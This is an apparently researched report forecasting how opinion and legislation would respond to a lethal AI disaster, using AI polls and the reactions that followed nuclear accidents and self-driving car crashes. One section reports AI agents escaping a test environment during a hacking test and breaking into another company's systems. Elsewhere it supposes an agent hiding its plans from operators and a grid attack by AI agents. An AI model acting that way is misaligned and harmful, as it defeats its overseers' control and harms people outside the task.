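Americans are more worried about AI than people in many other countries. In Pew's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 34% in the median country and 16% in South Korea. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia said products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese and Indonesian figures are probably too high, because Ipsos interviewed people online and its respondents in those countries were more urban and better educated than the population, but the gap is too wide for this to explain all of it.

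A disaster might shift opinion more in a country that views AI favorably, because opinion there has further to fall. But people there might also see a disaster caused by an American system as a failure of American companies, in which case their opinion of AI might shift less. Nobody has the data to tell which is more likely, so the estimated range for such a country should be wider, and wider still if its latest good poll dates from 2024 or 2025.

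### Concern and salience

None of the figures so far measures how important people think AI is compared with other issues. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% said that safety should come before innovation and 69% said that it was important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) said it was unclear how people ranked safety against competition with China. The same article called AI a key issue in the midterm elections but didn't rank the issues, so the claim is about what candidates were discussing and doesn't show what voters cared about most.

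Concern about AI seemed broad but not very personal. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but 30% of employed people were concerned about losing their own, and 10% were very concerned. Twenty-one percent of Americans said AI affected their daily lives a lot. Attention to AI wasn't growing much either. In February and March, 45% of people told Annenberg they had heard a lot or a great deal about AI, compared with 43% in June and July.

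The best measure of salience is an open question about the most important problem facing the country, asked before the interviewer has mentioned AI. A survey that starts with ten questions about AI will make it seem important to almost anyone. For example, a disaster might raise the share of people with a negative view of AI from 55% to 60%, and the share who name it as the country's biggest problem from 3% to 25%. A poll that asked only whether people view AI negatively would show a modest change, even though the number who might write to a legislator or change their vote over AI had grown about eightfold.

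Opposition to data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, can grow without people becoming more negative about AI itself. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in both of its surveys. Opposition to new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. When Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons in March, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Opposition to data centers is therefore a poor measure of how much people fear AI.

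### The July 2026 break-in as a small test

In July 2026, during an internal test that prompted OpenAI's models to attempt advanced hacking, AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21. Nobody died, but the incident is a rough test of whether public opinion changes after news that an AI system has escaped its makers' control and attacked another company.

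Quinnipiac asked its harm-or-good question in March and again in late September, nine weeks after the disclosure. The share who expected more harm than good went from 55% to 53%, and the share who expected more good stayed at 34%. The polls' margins of error were 3.3 and 3.5 points, so the margin for the difference between them is about 4.8 points. The true change in the share expecting more harm was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. A large lasting shift against AI on this question is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible, and a jump in late July could have faded before the September interviews.

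The lack of movement is more striking because there was other bad news besides the breach. In the weeks before the September poll, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI was outpacing its safety measures.

When Quinnipiac repeated its question about a data center in people's own community, opposition did rise, from 65% in March to 72% in September, more than the margin of error. But opposition was already rising before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Annenberg's second survey, which ended on July 19, two days before the disclosure, had found a 12-point rise on a similar question. A forecaster comparing only Quinnipiac's March and September polls could not have detected that earlier rise.

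Anger about AI rose too, although the timing is just as uncertain. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who were angry about AI went from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026, while overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at 46%. The researchers interviewed an opt-in sample from July 5 to August 1, so the 30% includes some people who answered before the disclosure and others who answered after it. Most of the increase could have happened at any time in the previous 20 months.

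Quinnipiac's 73% on human survival is the figure readers are most likely to mistake for an effect of the breach, but Quinnipiac reported no comparable figure in March, so we don't know whether it had risen.

Annenberg's survey would be the best baseline for this incident if its researchers questioned the same people again. Such a panel survey measures change more precisely than two separate samples because lasting differences between people cancel out. On AI's impact on the country, the 95% confidence interval for the change was 9.6 points wide when Annenberg compared the two full samples and 7.4 points wide when it compared each person's own two answers. A panel can also identify who changed their mind, not just the net change.

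Later polls will be harder to interpret. Giella describes a series of outages in November that affected email, air travel and banking. The outages increased concern about AI, even though officials said they were not a cyberattack. The midterm elections were held the same month. A shift in opinion between September and December could have come from the outages or the elections.

### The response in Congress

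Politicians reacted much faster than the public did in polls. On July 23, two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

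According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and it applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach prompted the bill, but the bill would probably not have covered it, because the breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

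The Senate responded later, on September 10, seven weeks after the disclosure, when Republican Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI and Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that lawmakers were also responding to Coxon's resignation two days earlier. The breach seems to have given politicians an example to use once something else had drawn attention to AI. In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that went well beyond a shutdown switch. It would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

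On September 16, Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to pass his own shutdown bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). His objection doesn't show how a majority would have voted.

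A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents on September 30. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, and that Senator Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. On September 29, a legal group had sued OpenAI over the breach. The suit sought a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission, but no damages. The same day, President Trump announced that AI companies had agreed to voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments, in place of new federal rules.

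By late November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee. Lieu hoped to pass it before the end of the year, and House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest position, which could help the bill in the next Congress. Within ten weeks, the breach had led to bills, a hearing and a lawsuit, but no federal law requiring a shutdown switch. General opinion of AI had not measurably changed in that time, which suggests that legislators may act before public opinion shifts.

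### Why the test says little about a lethal attack

The breach lacked most of the features that make people afraid. No one was killed or injured, and most Americans had no reason to feel that they had narrowly escaped harm. It was also easy to miss, since Hugging Face is well known to programmers but unfamiliar to most other people. Quinnipiac's September average may include people who had never heard of the breach, whereas nearly everyone would hear about an attack that killed hundreds.

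The harm-or-good question was also a poor way to detect a reaction, because it was about people's day-to-day lives, and a break-in at a software company doesn't make a chatbot less useful for homework or email. Someone alarmed by the news could still have given the same answer as in March. The breach would have confirmed what many others already believed. In the ABC poll in October, 73% said there was a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other danger on the list.

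It would be a mistake to scale this result up to predict the reaction to a more serious attack. If the breach had almost no effect on opinion, multiplying that effect by ten would still give a figure close to zero, even for an attack that killed many people. Reactions may depend on a threshold, with opinion changing little until people die and a great deal afterward. The breach is reasonable evidence about the next serious incident without casualties, but forecasting the reaction to a lethal attack requires evidence from disasters in which people died.

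## How far opinion moves in the first weeks

The best record of how far a disaster first moves opinion comes from polls on nuclear power, because pollsters were already asking about it before each of its three best-known accidents. The shifts varied widely. After Chernobyl, opposition to nuclear power rose by 36 percentage points in Yugoslavia and by 6 in the United States. The third step in a forecast is therefore to estimate the first shift for a particular country and poll question.

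### The three accidents

A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down on March 28, 1979, with no apparent damage to anyone's health. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviewed more than 40 polls from the months that followed. Before the accident, Americans had favored building more nuclear plants by about two to one, a lead of 26 points. Shortly afterward, the lead was 1 point. Every 1% of Americans who switch sides cuts the lead by 2 points, so the 25-point fall means about 12% had switched.

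Other countries reacted less consistently. Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World* found sizable increases in opposition in Canada and Sweden, but very little change in Japan and West Germany. People can evidently be alarmed by an accident without turning against the technology. In France, opposition seems to have fallen slightly, even though 76% of people called the accident serious or catastrophic.

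On April 26, 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a test. The explosion and fire killed 31 people, the authorities evacuated more than 100,000, and fallout reached most of Europe. Hohenemser and Renn (1988), in *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*, compared polls from just before and after the accident in 11 countries. Opposition to nuclear power rose more in countries where people received a higher average dose of radiation (correlation 0.82). Renn, in *Public responses to Chernobyl*, gives separate figures for West Germany and Britain.

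On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off the backup power needed to control its reactors. Explosions followed, and more than 150,000 people left the area. Within a month, WIN-Gallup International had polled people in 47 countries. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analyzed 41 of those countries, excluding Japan, and found that average support for nuclear power had fallen from 51% to 46.5%. *Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures* (Poortinga and Aoyagi, 2013) compared British and Japanese surveys from before the accident with others taken four or five months after it. *Public Support for Nuclear Power Falls Amid Japan Crisis*, a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reported a fall in American support.

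| Accident | Country | Answer counted | Before | After | Shift against nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | United States | Oppose more plants | about 26% | about 38% | about 12 |
| Chernobyl | Yugoslavia | Oppose nuclear power | 42% | 78% | 36 |
| Chernobyl | Greece | Oppose nuclear power | 28% | about 58% | about 30 |
| Chernobyl | Finland | Oppose nuclear power | not given | not given | about 30 |
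| Chernobyl | West Germany | Oppose the national program | 46% (1982) | 69% | 23 |
| Chernobyl | Britain | Want no further stations, or closures | 53% | 75% | 22 |
| Chernobyl | France | Oppose nuclear power | not given | not given | 12 |
| Chernobyl | United States | Oppose nuclear power | 43% | 49% | 6 |
| Fukushima | China | Favor nuclear power | 84% (remembered) | 70% | 14 |
| Fukushima | South Korea | Favor nuclear power | 87% (remembered) | 75% | 12 |
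| Fukushima | Japan | Would support new plants if safer | 41% (2007) | 30% (July 2011) | 11 |
| Fukushima | United States | Favor more nuclear power | 47% | 39% | 8 |
| Fukushima | 41 countries | Favor nuclear power | 51% (remembered) | 46.5% | 4.5 |
| Fukushima | Britain | Favorable view of nuclear power | about a third | about a third (August 2011) | about 0 |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because the questions differ and some of the baselines are years old. An old baseline can make an accident look far more influential than it was. In Gallup's *Nuclear Power Plant Fears*, opposition to a nuclear plant in people's own area rose from 45% in June 1976 to 60% in April 1979, just after Three Mile Island, but most of that rise probably happened before the accident. A Harris poll had already found 56% opposed in October 1978, and when CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated the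 Harris question after the accident, the result had hardly changed.

Different poll questions about the same accident can also give very different results. In the week after Three Mile Island, the share of Americans who called nuclear plants "not so safe" was only 2 points higher than in October 1978, while support for new plants changed much more. Resources for the Future found that opposition to new plants varied by 40 points depending on how much assurance of safety the question contained. Rewording a question after a disaster could therefore create a larger apparent shift than any in the table.

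### Repeated polls, panels and memory

Most of these figures come from repeated polls, in which pollsters ask a new sample the same question each time. These polls are cheap and often available, but they show only net change.

A panel survey also shows who changed their mind, but its first round has to take place before the disaster, which is a matter of luck. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (Verplanken, 1989) draws on a survey of Dutch citizens that happened to begin two months before the explosion. Verplanken questioned the same people again one month after it, when their attitudes had become more negative, and twice more by the end of 1987.

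Swiss researchers also happened to have surveyed people before Fukushima. Visschers and Siegrist (2013), in *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, surveyed 790 people five months before the accident and again directly after it. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, added a third survey in October 2011 and had 463 people who had answered all three. The accident reduced their acceptance of nuclear power, though *Public preference of electricity options* (2014) describes the effect as only moderate. If both studies used the same panel, as seems likely, about four in ten participants had dropped out by the third survey. This can bias the results if the people who left had reacted differently from those who stayed.

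If nobody polled people before an event, researchers can ask them afterward what they used to think. WIN-Gallup did this in 2011, asking people what they thought of nuclear power and then what they had thought before the earthquake. This let it compare dozens of countries, most of which had no recent poll, but it also means the 4.5-point average depends on people's memories.

Faulty memory can bias the result in either direction. Suppose support for nuclear power really fell from 55% to 47%. If half of those who changed their minds believed they had always been opposed, the remembered baseline would be 51%, and the shift would look like 4 points instead of 8. But some people who had always opposed nuclear power might wrongly recall supporting it before the accident. If they made up 3% of the sample and everyone else remembered correctly, the baseline would be 58% and the shift would look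 like 11 points.

Earlier research on memory mostly found that people underestimate how much their opinions have changed. Latré and colleagues expected people to overestimate the change after Fukushima, because the news was full of the accident and the survey mentioned it just before asking for their earlier view. Some Dutch evidence supports them. In *Individual differences in reverse Hindsight bias*, Verplanken and Pieters asked 212 people two months before Chernobyl how likely nuclear power was to cause many casualties in the Netherlands, and collected similar estimates in hindsight five months after the accident. Hindsight bias is the feeling of having known something all along. The reverse is the feeling, in the words of the paper's subtitle, that "I never thought something like Chernobyl would happen". It would make people remember their earlier view as too favorable and so exaggerate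 the shift.

Asking people whether an event changed their minds is no more reliable. In the Dutch panel, the change people reported was only weakly related to the change Verplanken observed. After Three Mile Island, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42% of Americans said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power. That is more than three times the share who seem to have changed sides. Many of the 42% may already have been opponents, or supporters who became less enthusiastic.

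### The dispute over the WIN-Gallup poll

In *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2013) analyzed WIN-Gallup answers from 42 countries to find out what predicts how strongly a country reacts. They concluded that support for nuclear power fell more in countries farther from Japan and in countries where the government put more pressure on the media. Support seemed to fall less where nuclear power supplied a larger share of the country's electricity. The finding on distance was the most surprising, since people usually worry more about a danger close to home.

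Latré and colleagues reanalyzed the same poll and rejected all three conclusions. They objected mainly to the number of independent observations. Distance, press freedom and nuclear share are features of countries, so everyone in Brazil has the same value for each. Interviewing another thousand people there would add almost no information about the effect of distance.

A multilevel model deals with this by grouping answers within people and people within countries. It then tests the effect of distance against the 41 countries rather than the 23,331 people interviewed. By a standard approximation, grouping multiplies the variance of an estimate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per country and ρ is the share of variation that lies between countries. Here m was about 569, and Latré and colleagues put ρ at 0.21 for support for nuclear power. The factor is therefore about 120,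 and the sample contains about as much information on a national characteristic as 194 independent people would. The factor may be smaller for changes in support, but ignoring it would still make chance differences between countries look significant. Latré and colleagues could not tell how the original study had handled the problem.

They also found that the original model had a term for how distance altered the accident's effect, but lacked the separate term it needed for distance itself. Support was already lower in countries far from Japan before the accident. Omitting the distance term may make this earlier gap look like a larger fall in support, which could explain the surprising result. Kim and colleagues also included Morocco, where support rose by 20 points, and excluded Germany, while Latré and colleagues did the reverse.

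In the new analysis, press freedom and nuclear share had no significant effect on the size of the fall, and the effect of distance reversed, with support falling more in countries near Japan. Support also fell more in the nine countries that were building reactors, perhaps because nuclear power was already being debated there.

Both surviving effects depend on a few countries. The effect of distance disappeared when Latré and colleagues removed China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam, and the effect of construction disappeared when they removed China and Russia. The construction effect also lost significance when they counted smaller changes of opinion, such as from "somewhat" to "strongly" opposed. The evidence supports a modest upward adjustment for countries close to a disaster, but it's too weak for precise adjustments based on other national characteristics.

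### Polls in place of memories

The reanalysis still relied on what people remembered. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) instead used polls from 1996 to 2016 collected by the London School of Economics. It found no significant effect of distance or nuclear share across 28 countries. Support fell less in countries with less press freedom, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues had reported.

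They also estimated that having nuclear reactors reduced the shift by 62 points, which is hard to believe because few countries moved that far in total. The 28 cases were probably too few for the model to separate closely related characteristics reliably. Another weakness is that they combined three different questions about nuclear power and used the most favorable result when a year had several polls.

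Their averages are more useful for setting a range. The median country shifted by 0.109 after Three Mile Island, 0.333 after Chernobyl and 0.165 after Fukushima. These figures appear to measure the lead of supporters over opponents, so halving them gives the share of people who changed sides, about 5%, 17% and 8%. In a separate analysis of 23 countries, support fell by 9 or 10 points after Fukushima.

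That is about twice the 4.5 points in the WIN-Gallup poll. Bauer and colleagues argue that people asked afterward overestimate how far their opinion has shifted, but on these averages the remembered change is smaller. The two data sets cover different countries, and the polls come from a longer period, so we can't tell from the comparison which way memory was biased. It does suggest that the typical shift after Fukushima was between 4 and 10 points.

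In the 11 countries with data on both accidents, the shift in opinion after Chernobyl had a correlation of 0.84 with the shift after Fukushima. Italy had the largest shift both times, and with so few countries, one such case can account for much of a correlation. Still, a country's reaction to a previous disaster may predict its reaction to a new one better than its distance from the new one does. No country has had a lethal AI disaster, so forecasters can't yet use this method for AI.

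### Why Britain barely moved and Japan did

Nick Pidgeon, Wouter Poortinga and a colleague predicted in 2008 that another major nuclear accident anywhere in the world would dramatically change British support for new reactors. The prediction failed after the Fukushima accident in 2011. British polls showed a moderate dip in support, but by August attitudes were slightly more favorable than before the accident. The share who wanted more nuclear power stations rose from 17% in 2010 to 23%, while the share who wanted to shut them all down fell from 13% to 11%.

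The cause of the accident probably explains part of this. Britain doesn't expect large earthquakes or tsunamis, so people could blame conditions that didn't apply at home. Nobody had died of radiation. The government quickly confirmed its plans for new reactors, and many people had already reluctantly accepted nuclear power as a way to limit climate change. News coverage also differed. Poortinga's *Nuclear Accidents and Public Opinion* cites a count of statements that Fukushima showed nuclear energy to be uncontrollable, which found 42 in German newspapers and television coverage and 8 in British coverage.

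About a month after the Fukushima accident, Jones, Elgueta and Eiser asked 140 staff and students at the University of Sheffield to design an electricity supply for Britain from five sources (*Reconciling nuclear risk*, 2015). The participants included about as much nuclear power as a different group had a year earlier. Supporters of nuclear power kept their view by stressing that Britain needed it. A small university sample is weak evidence of national opinion, but the result fits the polls.

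British opinion had shifted sharply over a nuclear accident before. Opposition to nuclear power rose by 22 points in the two months around Chernobyl. That accident killed people and spread fallout over Britain, and climate change was not yet an argument for reactors.

In Japan, people had to live with the evacuation and with doubts about whether the authorities had told them the truth. Earlier accidents, including one that killed two workers at a uranium plant, had already damaged the industry's reputation. Poortinga and Aoyagi found that the share of Japanese who considered the rules on nuclear power sufficient fell from 19% to 9%, and that willingness to accept new reactors to fight climate change fell from just over 30% to just over 20%. Writers who describe a collapse in Japanese opinion are right, because trust in the rules fell by more than half. Both shifts were only about 10 points,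 compared with 36 in Yugoslavia, but trust in the rules started at 19% and could not have fallen by more than 19 points.

### People who had already made up their minds

Polls after Three Mile Island suggested that people react to an accident in three ways. Undecided people tend to become opponents and stay that way. Some supporters waver, but may return to their old view if the accident does not affect them. Opponents feel vindicated, but pollsters cannot detect this with a question that has only two answers. Renn compared taking a position to an inoculation, because it seemed to protect committed supporters against bad news.

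Supporters of a technology can explain a disaster away by treating it as a freak event, arguing that conditions at home are different, putting more weight on the benefits, or expecting the lessons learned to make the technology safer. Defenders of AI could do all four after an attack. For example, a company could argue that its own conditions are different by blaming a competitor's safety practices.

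National figures partly support this account. Before Chernobyl, up to 30% of people in Greece and Yugoslavia had no opinion on nuclear power, and opinion in both countries shifted a lot after the accident. In the United States, where fewer than 5% were undecided, opposition rose by only 6 points. But opinion in Finland moved by about 30 points, even though equally few people there were undecided. Finland had received much more fallout than the United States. Firm opinions seem to limit how far people turn against a technology much more when an accident is distant than when it affects them directly.

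People can turn against a technology without feeling personally harmed by it. In one survey after Chernobyl, only 15% of West Germans were convinced that the fallout would damage their own health, but more than 70% wanted to ban or at least freeze nuclear power.

### A range for an AI disaster

Adding these shifts to a poll on AI would ignore how negative the baseline already is. If 28% oppose a technology, as in Greece before Chernobyl, 72% are left who could turn against it. If 53% already expect AI to do more harm than good, only 47% are left. It is safer to calculate what proportion of the remaining people moved:

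switching rate = (negative share after − negative share before) / (100 − negative share before)

For Britain after Chernobyl, this gives (75 − 53) / (100 − 53), or 47%. The rate was 43% in West Germany, 42% in Greece and 62% in Yugoslavia. In the United States, it was about 17% after Three Mile Island, which happened there but killed nobody. Distant accidents produced rates no higher than that: 11% in the United States after Chernobyl, and, after Fukushima, about 17% in the United States, about 9% across the WIN-Gallup countries and close to zero in Britain.

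If the grid attack described earlier, which kills 400 people, happened in the United States, a reasonable question to forecast would be Quinnipiac's on whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 2026, 53% said more harm. The switching rates after Three Mile Island (17%) and in Britain after Chernobyl (47%) can serve as low and high estimates. Yugoslavia's rate is probably too high to use here, because up to 30% of Yugoslavs had been undecided, while only about 13% of Americans gave Quinnipiac neither answer.

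| Assumption | Switching rate | First shift | Share expecting more harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 8 points | 61% |
| Central | 30% | 14 points | 67% |
| High | 47% | 22 points | 75% |

For the negative share to reach 67%, as in the central estimate, only half of those without an answer and about a fifth of those who expected more good would have to turn negative. Even the shift in the low estimate would be larger than the margin of error for the difference between two such polls, so a pollster should be able to detect it.

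This range comes from a handful of cases involving a different technology, so the true figure could easily fall outside it. Answers to a question about AI in daily life may shift less because many Americans use AI every day, whereas most never used a reactor. On the other hand, an attack on a grid by AI agents would be harder for Americans to dismiss than a reactor accident caused by an earthquake abroad. Without estimates of either effect, it seems better to widen the range than to shift it.

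If the same attack happened in a distant country, opinion in the United States would probably move much less. A switching rate between 0% and 17% gives a shift of 0 to 8 points, with a central estimate of about 5. Americans might react more strongly if an American company had built the system or if the same system was running in their own grid, because they could no longer treat the attack as a foreign problem.

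A forecast for several countries should give the country that suffered the attack its own estimate and start the others from the smaller shifts that followed distant accidents. The usual error is to generalize from the most affected country, and news coverage encourages it because reporters go where people are frightened and angry. After Chernobyl, opinion shifted by 36 points in Yugoslavia but by only 6 in the United States. Applying a 36-point shift to AI would raise Quinnipiac's figure from 53% to 89%, leaving at most 11% who expected AI to do more good than harm.

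## Whether one system's failure turns people against all AI

After a lethal attack, people could demand that one company withdraw its AI system, or that governments halt every system like it. The fourth step in a forecast is to estimate which demand will be stronger. Experiments and the history of self-driving cars suggest that this depends largely on whether people put rival companies' systems in the same category as the one that failed.

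### How far people generalize from one failure

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, comparing how people generalize from a machine's failure and from a human's. In one, 205 Americans read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes, and the second group rated a person in that job. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, on a scale from 1 to 7.

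The difference is 0.36 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. A randomly chosen participant who had read about the algorithm would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 60% of the time. The effect was almost the same in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans (0.35) and among 202 people with a background in technology (0.34), so technical knowledge doesn't seem to prevent it.

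Longoni and colleagues think people generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's because they see algorithms as more alike than humans are. To test this, they told some of the 403 participants in another experiment that states hired different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common. Participants who weren't told this rated a second algorithm 0.89 points more likely to fail than a second person. Among those who were told, the gap was only 0.19 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision.

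One of the smaller experiments is the most relevant to the choice between a recall and a ban. Longoni and colleagues described the same error to 299 people, attributing it to an algorithm, a person or a brand, and asked how likely another of the same kind was to fail. People thought failure was most likely for another algorithm, with an average rating of 5.14, compared with 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. People who blame "AI" for a disaster may therefore expect more trouble from rival systems than people who blame the company would.

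In all the experiments described here, everyone read about a failure. Participants expected more errors from a second algorithm than from a second person, but some may have distrusted algorithms before they started reading, so the results don't show how much of that expectation came from the story.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) compared people who had seen a statistical model make mistakes with people who had not. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants played an admissions officer predicting how well business students would do. Some first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw how far off each one was. Their confidence in the model averaged 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no predictions, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Participants who saw their own errors lost less confidence in themselves,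 although their errors were larger on average. But Dietvorst and colleagues didn't ask about any model other than the one that had made the mistakes.

### Less anger at machines

People may expect other machines to fail without being especially angry at the one that did. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told 770 participants about a company that hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human recruiter had given them low ratings. Outrage averaged 61 out of 100 when the algorithm was responsible and 73 when the recruiter was, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. In five replications, the difference ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations and was smallest in the largest sample, 1,503 people in Britain.

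Participants were less outraged at the algorithm than at a person because they thought it was less prejudiced, and they were less likely to hold the company legally liable for what an algorithm had done. This suggests that a company might escape some of the anger after an accident by blaming its software, at least until people learn who built it and how.

The direction of the effect isn't settled, however. Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, 2022) reported that participants in four studies, 1,252 people in total, saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing.

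Longoni and colleagues cite two experiments from 2020 in which people considered harm to a pedestrian more permissible when an automated vehicle caused it than when a human driver did. This leniency may not extend to a lethal AI attack, because a self-driving car that fails to brake has no apparent motive, whereas an AI agent that hid its plans from its operators would look as if it had one. Even where people are less angry, they may still want restrictions, just as someone can be less angry about a faulty brake than about a drunk driver and still want every car with that brake off the road.

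Support for regulation may also shift by a different amount than opinion of the technology. In a May 2024 survey experiment, Americans who read a mock news article about the risks of AI supported its further development 0.67 points less on a seven-point scale than those who read only a definition. They rated federal regulation only 0.21 points more important. The article described harms such as surveillance and serious errors rather than a deadly attack, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the response to an attack would be.

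### Self-driving cars after the Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The American Automobile Association (AAA) asked drivers in December 2017 and again in April 2018 whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. According to Fortune (2018), the share who were afraid rose from 63% to 73%. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported that the rise was largest among millennials, from 49% to 64%.

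AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general, so one company's crash seems to have made people more afraid of the whole category, as we would expect from the experiments. The switching rate was (73 − 63) / (100 − 63), or 27%, compared with 17% after Three Mile Island, though the crash killed one person.

The crash may not account for all of the increase. A Tesla driver died in a crash in California the same month, and AAA's figure often moves by ten points or more between surveys. The later figures in the table come from *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*, Carey's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future*, and My Central Oregon's *AAA*.

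| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Accidents since the previous survey shown |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Uber and Tesla deaths, March 2018 |
| Early 2019 | 71% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| 2024 | 66% | Cruise accident, October 2023 |
| 2025 | 61% | |

The 15-point fall during 2017 and the 13-point rise between 2022 and 2023 were both larger than the change after Tempe. A forecaster who compared one survey from before an accident with one from after it could easily mistake such a change for a reaction to the accident.

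Between April 2018 and 2025, the share of drivers who were afraid of self-driving vehicles fell from 73% to 61%, but the share who would trust one also fell, from 20% to 13%. The share who were unsure rose from 7% to 26%.

### Cruise and Waymo

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because regulators said the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

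Cruise's main rival, Waymo, kept its permits and continued to grow. By August 2025 it was running robotaxis in five cities, according to Molla (2025), and Gizmodo later put the number at 11. Similarly, after the earlier crash in Tempe, Uber halted its self-driving operations, while Waymo started a paid service near Phoenix, in the same state, before the end of that year.

General fear of self-driving cars didn't rise after the Cruise accident either. AAA's figure was 68% in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024. Fear was already high, though, and Waymo expanded without winning most people over. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. adults say they would be uncomfortable* reported that in February 2026, 71% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 5% said they had ever ridden in one.

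The field evidence therefore matches the experiments on opinion after Tempe but not on the consequences. Fear extended to self-driving cars in general, yet Uber and Cruise withdrew while Waymo stayed. Regulators issued permits company by company, so they could punish Cruise for its own conduct without deciding whether all robotaxis were safe. People who feared the cars could also decline to ride in them. Neither condition would necessarily hold after an attack on a power grid, because no comparable permit system covers AI models and people can't opt out of being attacked.

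Polls on restricting self-driving cars are mixed. In the survey Molla described, about half of Americans thought Tesla's Full Self-Driving software should be illegal. This would be a demand aimed at Tesla in particular only if fewer people wanted to ban Waymo's cars. In *Poll*, Ardary (2026) reports that Texans supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability for the companies.

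People distinguish between kinds of automation. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers with at least some familiarity with vehicle automation became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis and private cars from 2019 to 2025, but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. An AI disaster might similarly turn people against autonomous agents without changing their opinion of weather forecasting or medical imaging.

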